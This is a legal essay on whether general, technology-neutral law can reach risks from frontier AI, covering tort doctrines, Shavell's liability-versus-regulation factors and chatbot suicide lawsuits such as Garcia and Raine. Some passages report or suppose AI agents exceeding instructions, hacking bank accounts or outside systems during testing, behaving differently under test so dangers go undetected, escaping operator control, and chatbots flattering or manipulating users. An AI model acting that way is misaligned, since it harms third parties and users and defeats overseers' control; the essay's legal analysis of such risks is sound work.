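# Whether technology-neutral law can reach risks that only frontier AI systems pose

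## The claim, the law it relies on and the risks in question

Technology-neutral law regulates conduct or harm without naming the technology involved. For example, a rule that forbids businesses to mislead their customers covers a shop assistant, a printed leaflet and a chatbot alike, whereas a rule that chatbots must announce that they are machines covers only chatbots. Lawmakers value neutral rules mainly because such rules need less rewriting as technology changes. The European Union built technology neutrality into its telecommunications framework in 2002 so that regulators would not favour one kind of network over another, and it has relied on the principle in digital policy since. Neutral rules tend to be vague, so courts and agencies have to work out how a broad phrase applies to a machine that its drafters never saw.

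A frontier system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system at or near the highest general capability of its time, and a company that trains one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a frontier developer. In the United States, few rules constrain these companies before harm occurs. Until that changes, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), governing frontier AI is left largely to the common law of torts, the judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. Many governments and legal scholars hold that general law on negligence, defective products, consumer protection, privacy and computer crime can handle advanced AI without rules written for it.

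### Two versions of the claim

That view has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version is that existing law applies to AI, so nobody escapes a duty because a machine performed the act. The ambitious version is that existing law leaves so little uncovered that legislators don't need to write rules for AI at all.

American attorneys general have repeatedly asserted the modest version of the claim, which hardly anyone disputes. Connecticut's William Tong stressed in a February 2026 memorandum that using AI exempts nobody from civil rights, privacy, consumer protection or antitrust law, according to CBIA's *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026), a summary from a business association. California's Rob Bonta said that "existing California laws apply to both the development and use of AI", as quoted by the law firm Freshfields. CLEAR's *US attorneys general*, a July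 2026 notice to professional regulators, reports a joint statement by several other attorneys general making the same point.

The slide to the ambitious version is easy to miss. Buchalter's *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the Connecticut memorandum, is right that a state can bring a case involving AI without an AI statute. But the statutes in that memorandum concern the use of AI in commercial decisions, where there is a business, a customer and a decision that one can inspect. It doesn't follow that the same state would have a case against a developer whose system escaped from a test, or that a case brought afterwards would have prevented anything. A law can apply to an event and still give the victim no remedy, or give one only after a harm that money cannot repair. (Scholars also dispute whether neutrality suits AI in the first place.)

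### Negligence

Negligence makes a person or company liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law.

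In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that everyone has a general duty to avoid injuring the bodies and property of people their activities foreseeably endanger. For purely financial or emotional harm, the duty applies only in special situations. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose carelessness leads an AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a customer. The customer has no claim against the developer under black-letter negligence law, because the developer had no duty to guard against that kind of loss.

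To decide whether there was a breach, judges and juries ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place. They look at industry practice and safety statutes, and a developer that falls below either risks being found in breach. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that this standard refers to a reasonable *person*. It works when the question is whether a company's staff trained, tested and released a system with care, but it is much harder to apply when the harmful choice was the system's own. No court can find an AI system negligent, since the system is not a legal person, so the claimant has to trace the harm back to some human decision. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls this a "responsibility gap", because the system's independence hides the human choices behind it and the system cannot bear responsibility itself.

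Foreseeability matters at every stage of the negligence inquiry. Courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and note that courts sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because liability would seem unfair. What counts as foreseeable also changes as AI incidents are reported. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, after published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, anyone deploying an agent knows or ought to know that such harm can occur. If so, negligence law has adapted without new legislation, much as its defenders promise. The first victims of a new kind of failure still have the weakest case, because they have no earlier incidents to cite.

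A claimant can fail to prove causation for more ordinary reasons. If a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's system the criminal used.

### What strict liability changes

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so breach is not at issue. The economist Steven Shavell (2008) compares this rule with negligence using a simple model in *Liability for Accidents*. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if one happens. The socially best level of care, *x\**, minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*. A strictly liable injurer bears both costs and so chooses *x\**. If courts set the negligence standard at *x\**, that rule leads to the same level of care, because meeting the standard is the cheapest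 way to avoid paying damages.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how often they lead an injurer to run the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reasonable precautions for an experiment cost $1 million and leave a 1 per cent chance of a $200 million accident. The expected harm is $2 million, so the experiment's full cost to society is $3 million. A strictly liable developer bears all of it. Under negligence, a careful developer bears only the $1 million, so it will go ahead with an experiment that is worth $2 million to it. Shavell adds that negligence has the same weakness for any conduct that courts find hard to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. This makes the weakness especially important for companies whose business is research.

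Strict liability still leaves the claimant a good deal to prove, including that the defendant caused the loss. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls it a work-around for cases where causation or foreseeability is hard to establish, but it helps much more with foreseeability. Courts also reserve it mainly for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that judges rarely add activities to the list and seldom apply the doctrine to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession. Some proposals would therefore change the rule by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm.

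### Product liability, consumer protection and privacy

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. The claimant must show that the thing was a product, that its manufacture, design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the injury. This branch mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones, though people often describe it as strict. In many American states, a design counts as defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so design claims there still depend on foreseeability.

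Before any of that applies, the AI system must be a product, and somebody must have sold or distributed it. Software has long been hard to classify as a good or a service, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled the question. The second requirement excludes systems that a developer uses only inside the company, stolen systems, and many systems that developers give away. If a model breaks out of its testing environment before release, nobody has sold it, and it may not count as a product.

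Consumer protection law forbids misleading and unfair practices in trade. Fault matters less than in negligence, and claimants often need not prove that the business meant to deceive. Public officials can usually sue as well as customers, which helps when each customer has lost too little to bother. However, the law presupposes a trader and a customer, and a hospital whose computers go down because of someone else's AI system has not bought anything from the developer or read its advertising.

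Privacy law requires organisations that collect, hold or use personal information to have a lawful reason for using it, to keep it reasonably secure and, in many places, to report breaches. The security duty applies before anything goes wrong, unlike most of tort law. Privacy law applies only when the information concerns an identifiable person and an organisation is in charge of it. An agent that opens medical records meets both conditions, though it may be unclear whether the agent's developer counts as having collected anything. Privacy law does not cover an agent that shuts down a power station without accessing personal information.

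### Computer crime

The criminal law of hacking depends most heavily on a human actor. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes, among other things, intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor must prove the access, the lack of authorisation and the mental element, meaning the knowledge, intention or recklessness the offence requires. If a criminal tells an AI system to break into a bank's computers, the criminal intended the break-in and the case is ordinary. But when an AI agent breaks in while pursuing a harmless task, there may be no person who intended it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, describes this as a challenge to the foundations of existing regulation, because liability in UK law so often depends on what a person expected, knew or intended.

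Lawyers call the missing step attribution, which means treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company. In Ramakrishnan's example of a case without it, a malfunctioning model repeatedly enters a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. The model might have violated the hacking statute if the law treated models as able to break laws. The law does not, and tort law offers no compensation for this kind of intrusion, so the company bears its own costs unless a court creates a new duty for the developer.

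### Three risks

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) focuses on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. The risks that are hardest for existing law to address fall under malicious use and malfunctions. They need separate names because the law applies differently to each.

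**Agentic misbehaviour** is harmful or forbidden action that an agent takes without being asked to. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps and tools with little human direction. (In law the word means a person who acts for another, whom this report calls a "legal agent".) Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user tells a model to make money and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. The harm is ordinary theft, and its victims know what they have lost, but the case is new because there is no human wrongdoer.

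A **dangerous capability** is an ability that could cause grave harm if used, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. In a second sketch from the same article, a developer releases a model without checking how criminals might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Criminals wrote worms and states built biological weapons long before AI, but frontier systems change how many people could do so. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The evidence on hacking is firmer. By early 2026, according to company security analyses, criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in real operations. In April, Anthropic announced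 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system.

**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts outside its operator's control. The term covers anything from an hour-long escape during testing to an irreversible catastrophe, and arguments about it go wrong when people don't say how serious an event they mean. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, and that there was too little evidence to say how today's abilities would scale. That judgement was soon out of date for small incidents, though not necessarily for catastrophes, because in the summer of 2026 developers disclosed that agents under test had broken into outside companies' systems. A short escape that damages a stranger's computers is a familiar kind of harm, even if its cause is unfamiliar. A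 system that its operator cannot switch off is a new kind of problem, because most legal remedies assume that the defendant can obey a court's order to stop.

Some features are common to all three risks. The obvious ones are speed and volume, since agents could do at superhuman scale what people already do one act at a time. *Superintelligence and Law* adds that very large numbers of agents might rapidly make small decisions that are each harmless but destructive in sum, and then a claimant may have no single wrongful act to point to. The feature with the most direct legal effect is probably that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go undetected before release. A developer that tested diligently but missed the danger could then defeat a negligence claim because of that diligence, though strict liability would still apply.

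### Shavell's four factors

Whether existing law is enough depends on the alternative. The standard framework for comparing liability with regulation comes from Shavell (1983), *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a working paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Shavell treats both systems as ways to reduce accidents. Liability works through the prospect of paying damages after harm, while regulation imposes requirements beforehand. He uses four factors to determine which works better for a given activity.

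This contrast differs from the one between general law and AI law. The duty to keep personal data secure is general law that works in advance, and the Future of Life Institute's bill is AI law that works through liability. But the argument for existing law relies mostly on tort, so Shavell's factors are directly relevant to it.

The first consideration is whether the company running a risk understands it better than officials do. If it does, liability has the advantage, because the company can choose its own precautions and pay for its mistakes. Frontier developers do know more about their systems than any regulator. But Ramakrishnan notes that no one understands some of the gravest risks well, and that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating those risks and disclosing what they find.

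Another factor is the defendant's ability to pay. Lawyers and economists call a defendant judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to cover the harm it could cause. Such a defendant has too little reason to be careful, since it cannot lose more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that this problem affects large firms as well as individuals, and cites strong evidence of it in environmental liability. Frontier developers are rich enough to pay for most accidents, so this factor weakens the case for liability mainly where the possible harm is catastrophic. Regulation does not depend on the defendant's wealth in the same way, because an official can demand a precaution before any harm occurs.

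An injurer may also escape suit because victims cannot identify it, because each has lost too little to justify a claim, or because the evidence has gone. In principle, courts can correct for this by increasing damages. If an injurer pays for only one harm in four, Shavell would set damages at four times the harm, so that the expected payment equals the harm. But nobody knows this fraction for harm by AI systems that victims cannot trace. Increasing damages also does not help if the defendant was already unable to pay.

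The last factor is what each system costs to run. Litigation consumes a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, by the estimates Shavell cites. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly reports that about half of tort compensation goes to victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the American no-fault scheme for vaccine injuries. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell 2012) shows one way in which liability saves money. Courts examine a defendant's care only when harm has occurred, whereas inspectors must check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong. The saving is greatest for rare accidents, but if a rare accident is also enormous, the defendant may be unable to pay for the harm.

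Shavell concluded that societies had, broadly speaking, chosen sensibly between liability and regulation, leaving the typical tort to liability and directly constraining activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he found that neither is necessarily better and that using both for the same activity is generally best, since regulators lack perfect information and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay. Anyone who holds that existing law is enough therefore has to show both that a court could hear the case and that, for the risk in question, rules imposed beforehand would add too little to be worth their cost.

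## The argument for relying on existing law

People who would rely on existing law point out that courts have coped with unfamiliar machines before. Dickinson (2026) makes this case at length in *Law Proofing the Future* and opposes almost all technology-specific legislation. One example is the passenger elevator, first installed in 1857 by a New York department store, which removed it because customers refused to ride it. When elevator accidents reached the courts, judges applied general principles, asking whether builders and owners had taken reasonable care and treating trade custom as relevant but not decisive. Legislatures passed detailed elevator laws anyway. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning.

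The elevator is a weaker example for relying on existing law than it looks. In 1895 a Wisconsin court declined to class elevators as imminently dangerous, and it upheld the dismissal of a claim against a manufacturer because the claimant had no contract with the company. General law applied to elevators but gave the claimant no remedy, and strict liability for defective products did not arrive until the middle of the twentieth century. Some of the statutes written specifically for elevators also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem sensible.

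Dickinson is more convincing on defamation by chatbots. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company faced libel liability because its directory had changed a garage's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear", presumably without meaning to insult the garage. Liability for defamation depends on who published a statement and with what degree of fault, not on whether a person composed the words. Dickinson concludes that an AI developer is liable for a false accusation if a defective design caused it, or if the developer learns of it and keeps publishing it when it could correct the error.

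### When nobody can find the fault

Cases are harder when something goes wrong inside the system and nobody can say why. A coding choice, poor training data or an interaction between several components might make a self-driving car swerve to avoid an obstacle that does not exist. Dickinson concedes that traditional ways of finding fault work less well here, but argues that the common law already offers several responses.

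One option is to change nothing, so that people who cannot prove a wrong rely on their own insurance. Another is to apply true strict liability to AI systems that cause physical injury. A third option is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine under which a court presumes carelessness if that kind of accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness. The defendant must then show that it took adequate care. In 2013 a federal court used similar reasoning when it let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed, although the claimants' expert could not identify the precise software fault. Dickinson also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all actors, human and artificial, doing the same task.

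These are serious answers for cars, but they are less helpful for frontier systems, because both the presumption of carelessness and Diamantis's standard depend on knowing what ordinarily happens. No court knows how often a carefully tested frontier system escapes from its testing environment, and there is no comparison group like the one human drivers provide for cars. Strict liability avoids that difficulty, but American judges seldom extend it to new activities.

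### Why special rules might do worse

Even if general law is imperfect, legislators may not know enough to improve on it. Dickinson takes this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge a central planner would need is scattered among millions of people and often impossible to write down. To regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would have to understand both the sensors and how much risk people in different places will accept for convenience. After a century of research, experts still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so Dickinson sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI today.

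Companies can also capture the lawmaking process. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy act, which legislators rushed through to head off a stricter ballot initiative, using some language from lobbyists. Large companies could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones. Established companies can profit from rules that burden newcomers, and ICLE's *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* makes that complaint about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who suggested to a Senate committee that the United States needs a central AI regulator.

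The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that favours light regulation, gives the economic version of the argument in comments to the White House science office. It warns of "targeting errors", rules that forbid useful applications while missing the harmful ones. It also says that waiting has an option value, because regulators can write better rules once they have seen what goes wrong.

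An example with invented figures shows how option value works. A rule costs $100 million, which nobody can recover, and there is an even chance that the technology it governs is dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do $150 million of harm unless the rule is in force. Adopting the rule now costs $100 million and avoids an expected $75 million of harm, a net loss of $25 million. If regulators first find out whether the danger is real, there is an even chance that they will spend $100 million to avoid $150 million of harm; otherwise they spend nothing. The expected gain is $25 million, minus any harm that occurs during the wait. That harm may be trivial for a chatbot that gives bad shopping advice, but for a system that helps someone make a biological weapon, it could exceed all the other amounts in the calculation. Option value therefore favours waiting only when early accidents are likely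 to be small and repairable.

ICLE cites commercial spaceflight as a precedent. In 2004 Congress temporarily barred the Federal Aviation Administration from issuing safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight, unless a serious incident occurred, and later extensions carried the bar to 2023. Operators had to disclose the risks to passengers in writing and obtain their consent, and they remained liable in tort. ICLE credits this policy with the growth of an industry that now has reusable rockets and private space stations. But the agency still licensed launches, investigated accidents and enforced safety standards to protect the general public. Congress suspended advance regulation only for risks to passengers, who had consented to them. A company whose computers an escaped AI agent breaks into has not consented, so it is much more like a bystander than a passenger.

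### What the defenders concede

The libertarian Cato Institute argues that good general law focuses on the harm or the bad actor and ignores the tool. Its examples mostly involve professionals using AI at work. The American brokerage industry's self-regulator responded to AI by referring firms to existing rules, and courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed briefs citing cases invented by an AI system. Australia's government has taken a similar position on existing law. ICLE makes the argument most directly in its shorter brief, where it describes the proper unit of legal analysis as "the actions of criminals and the harms they cause", not the AI itself. This approach is sensible for a criminal who uses a chatbot for fraud, but it is less clear how it applies when an AI agent steals money without being told to.

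Both organisations admit that existing law sometimes fits AI badly. The Cato Institute accepts that some rules may be ill-suited and that agencies may apply them too eagerly. It suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which officials suspend some requirements for a limited time and test whether they are still needed. ICLE lists many federal rules that assume a human operator. For example, pilots must hold a medical certificate, which makes no sense for an autonomous flight system, and a brake standard for cars requires control by foot.

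They treat these assumptions almost entirely as obstacles to using AI. But a rule written for humans can also fail to protect anyone when a machine does the job, as may happen with hacking offences that require intention. ICLE also wants Congress to override state laws on the design, development and training of AI models. That goes well beyond relying on existing law, because it would stop states from adding to it even if they found gaps.

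Dickinson concedes that new technology very often requires some legal innovation, though usually only a clarification of how old rules apply. He argues that any change should be "rare, modest, and general". That standard leaves room for a broad statute on strict liability, but probably not for one aimed only at frontier developers.

### Critics of neutrality

Other scholars doubt that neutral wording is as neutral as it looks. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016) takes as its main example the US Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) summarises the argument that the Act still reflects the technology of its day. The Act gives authors separate rights to copy, distribute and perform their work, as though these were always separate activities. But an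 internet transmission can be both a stream and a download, and so involve two of those rights. Hacking law may similarly assume that whoever enters a computer has a mind a court can examine.

Greenberg also thinks neutral laws leave difficult questions open for too long. Every general rule has unclear cases. In the standard example, from the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, a rule against vehicles in the park might or might not exclude an ambulance. Broadly worded rules tend to have more such cases, and legislators who think they have written a future-proof law see no reason to revisit it. Courts then have to decide the unclear cases one lawsuit at a time, not always consistently. They found different grounds of liability for Napster, Aimster and Grokster, although all three let people download music without paying. Greenberg would instead write copyright law around defined categories of technology.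 Linford agrees with most of the criticism but doubts this solution, because each category would have unclear cases of its own.

Paul Ohm goes further and counts it as an advantage that specific laws go out of date. His 2010 article on American surveillance law, in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology*, discusses a 1978 statute that treated radio and wire communications differently. At the time, almost all long-distance international calls travelled by satellite. By 2007 most of them travelled through fibre-optic cables, and intelligence agencies complained that they now needed court orders to monitor foreigners abroad. Congress removed the distinction for foreign targets. A defender of neutrality would see the old distinction as a clear example of a rule that technology made obsolete. Ohm replies that its obsolescence forced the agencies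 to go back to Congress for a change in the law. The neutral replacement applies without another vote to any future communications technology, even one that threatens privacy in a new way.

Ohm was worried about unchecked government power, so the argument does not fully apply to lawsuits against companies. But it does show that choosing a law's wording also means choosing who will decide later. Ohm also notes that most laws fall between neutral and specific. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act names computers, but defines them so broadly that one court said the definition covered every cell phone and iPod. Dickinson uses the same Act to illustrate the dangers of technology-specific lawmaking. So part of the existing law that people propose to rely on began as technology-specific law, which they warn against.

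In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) takes a more moderate view, treating neutrality as a trade-off between making rules last and making clear what they require. The right balance depends partly on how fast the technology changes and how urgently people need certainty. Koops suggests combining abstract and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically. For frontier AI, the pace of change favours abstract rules, but the size of the possible harm makes certainty urgent.

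The EU's AI Act gives both sides some support. As a law about AI, it is neutral only in the narrower sense that it does not favour one AI technique over another. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems mainly according to their use, and it did not address general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added duties for the developers of such models, although France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act should regulate applications and not the technology itself. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, argues that the Act would have been severely outdated without this technology-specific addition. This is probably the best evidence against relying on neutrality for frontier systems, because the original approach worked only for systems whose uses legislators could list in advance.

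The think tank CERRE (2025) argues that parts of the EU AI Act risk locking in particular technologies and business arrangements. *LLMs Meet the AI Act* warns against revising the law too often to keep up with technical advances.

### What should be true if existing law is enough

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues finds that the suitability of existing liability law for general-purpose AI "remains uncertain", though it takes no side on neutrality. Some experts expect liability to provide basic protection for victims. But harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice, especially when developers do not fully disclose how they manage risk. Developers, application builders, deployers and users also share responsibility, and the growing use of agents that work with less human oversight adds to the uncertainty. A lawsuit can partly overcome the lack of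 disclosure, because American courts can order defendants to hand over internal documents, but a claimant first has to know whom to sue.

Actual cases can reduce this uncertainty. If the defenders of existing law are right about frontier risks, then we should expect the following:

- When an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, courts can usually find a person or company whose own conduct was wrongful, or can hold someone liable without fault.
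- Victims can find out which system harmed them and prove the connection, with help from presumptions if necessary.
- Judges adapt old doctrines soon enough to influence what developers do next, and the adapted doctrines give victims a remedy as well as a hearing.
- Early failures cause losses that defendants can pay for, so that courts and regulators have time to learn from them.
- Rules written specifically for frontier systems, such as those that apply above a fixed amount of training computation, soon become outdated or miss their target, and prevent little harm that general law would not have prevented anyway.

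## Product liability and consumer law in suits over chatbot injuries

Existing law has its best chance of meeting these expectations in lawsuits over injuries to chatbot users. The company released the system, the injured person used it, and courts have long compensated families for a death. The user's account usually contains a transcript of the conversations, so the family knows which system to blame, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted theft may never learn which system was used. Nobody has to decide what the chatbot intended, because the law classes AI systems as objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* names product liability as one way courts trace harm done by an object to a person or company.

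### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known ruling comes from a federal court in Florida. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had started using it shortly after he turned 14. He killed himself in February 2024, after long conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. Fortune (2026) lists negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability among the claims she and other families brought. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia alleged that the company designed the app to manipulate users, with a program that passed itself off as a real person and even a lover.

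Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* before trial, arguing among other things that software is a service and so falls outside product liability. On such a motion, the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. The May 2025 ruling therefore did not determine what caused Sewell's death.

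Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, but she treated Character.AI as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Some of Garcia's complaints were about things the characters had said, including remarks about suicide. Conway answered that these conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

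This distinction is easy to apply to an age check or a memory feature that stores personal details, but harder to apply to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with their beliefs. Developers can increase or reduce sycophancy in training, which makes it look like a design choice, but users encounter it only as words. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reads the ruling as directed at how the system interacts with people, including its defaults and missing safeguards. On that reading, sycophancy probably counts as design.

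### Is its output protected speech?

Character Technologies also relied on the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts have often dismissed lawsuits that blame a death on a song, a film or a game. In 1988, for example, a California appeal court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's music had led a young man to kill himself. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds much precedent on the company's side. It also describes a second argument, that Character.AI's users have a right to receive what it produces.

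Conway accepted part of this defence. She found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech, according to a news report republished by the Free Speech Center. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech organisation, calls the judge's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she got it wrong. They have a point, because a government ban on chatbots discussing abortion would restrict what people can read, even though no human wrote the answers. But a chatbot, unlike a song, responds to one person, who may have just described a plan to die. A therapist who encouraged such a plan could not escape a malpractice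 claim by calling the advice speech.

An appeal court might have settled the matter, but a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and no jury heard the evidence.

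### Raine v. OpenAI

A California lawsuit against a frontier developer raises the same questions. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to do it, and they claim damages for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. Those earlier thoughts do not defeat the claim by themselves, because in California a cause need only be a substantial factor in the harm. OpenAI can present these directions to seek help as proof that its safeguards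 worked, while the Raines can reply that the system detected the danger each time and carried on talking.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with 11 other suits against OpenAI, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order, in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all 12 suits, including any dispute over whether the claims were legally sound, until a new judge took over. At the latest reported hearing, in July, that judge was still planning how to proceed. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the claimants' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further suits in October.

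### What makes a design defective

California courts use two tests for defective design, which the state supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Parents who let a child use a homework tool do not expect it to discuss methods of suicide. However, courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that people have no settled expectations of a technology that reached the public only in November 2022.

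The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. A jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost and what users would have lost with it. In their petition in the coordinated cases, the claimants object to ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, sycophancy and round-the-clock availability, and to the way it persistently prolongs conversations.

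For the last of these, a safer alternative might end the conversation when a user asks about methods of suicide and offer to connect them to a crisis line. Let *C* be the yearly cost of this alternative, including the cost to users, *n* the number of deaths it would prevent in a year, and *V* the value of preventing one death. The existing design fails the test if *nV* is greater than *C*.

Some made-up figures show what the parties would argue about. Suppose the alternative design interrupts a million conversations a year. Some of the people interrupted are novelists or nurses, and some are unhappy people who would have been better off continuing to talk. If each interruption costs $4 on average and the system costs $1 million a year to run, *C* is $5 million. If *V* is $10 million, the existing design is defective if the alternative would prevent more than one death every two years. A real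 jury would weigh these factors much more loosely, and it would have to subtract from *n* any deaths that the abrupt endings caused.

So the result may depend on *n* and, because *n* is hard to estimate, on who has to prove it. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In many other states, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Chatbots at least produce plenty of evidence. The petition cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even a rare harm should appear in the company's records, which a court can order it to produce.

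The claimants can also point to OpenAI's later improvements, such as the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August 2026 with stronger protections around suicide. California allows a claimant to use a later improvement as evidence in a strict liability claim, though not to prove negligence. But Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. OpenAI could use that finding to argue that safer designs prevent fewer deaths than their descriptions suggest.

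### When the wrong is a safety claim

State attorneys general have avoided many of these difficulties by suing over what OpenAI said about ChatGPT. Florida sued first, in June 2026, over alleged safety risks. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits in their own state courts. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, about products that were harmful. They also allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and fed users' delusions, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

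In a deception case, the misleading statement is itself the violation. Under the Federal Trade Commission's test, which many state laws resemble, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. An attorney general does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. In *Raine*, causation is the point OpenAI contests most strongly.

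Under its substantiation doctrine, the commission can challenge a factual claim without proving it false if the business had no reasonable basis for the claim before making it. If a company told parents that its chatbot was safe for 13-year-olds but had no tests to support this, the claim could be deceptive even if most 13-year-olds came to no harm. The First Amendment is also much less of an obstacle here, because it does not protect misleading advertising, and the words in dispute are the company's own.

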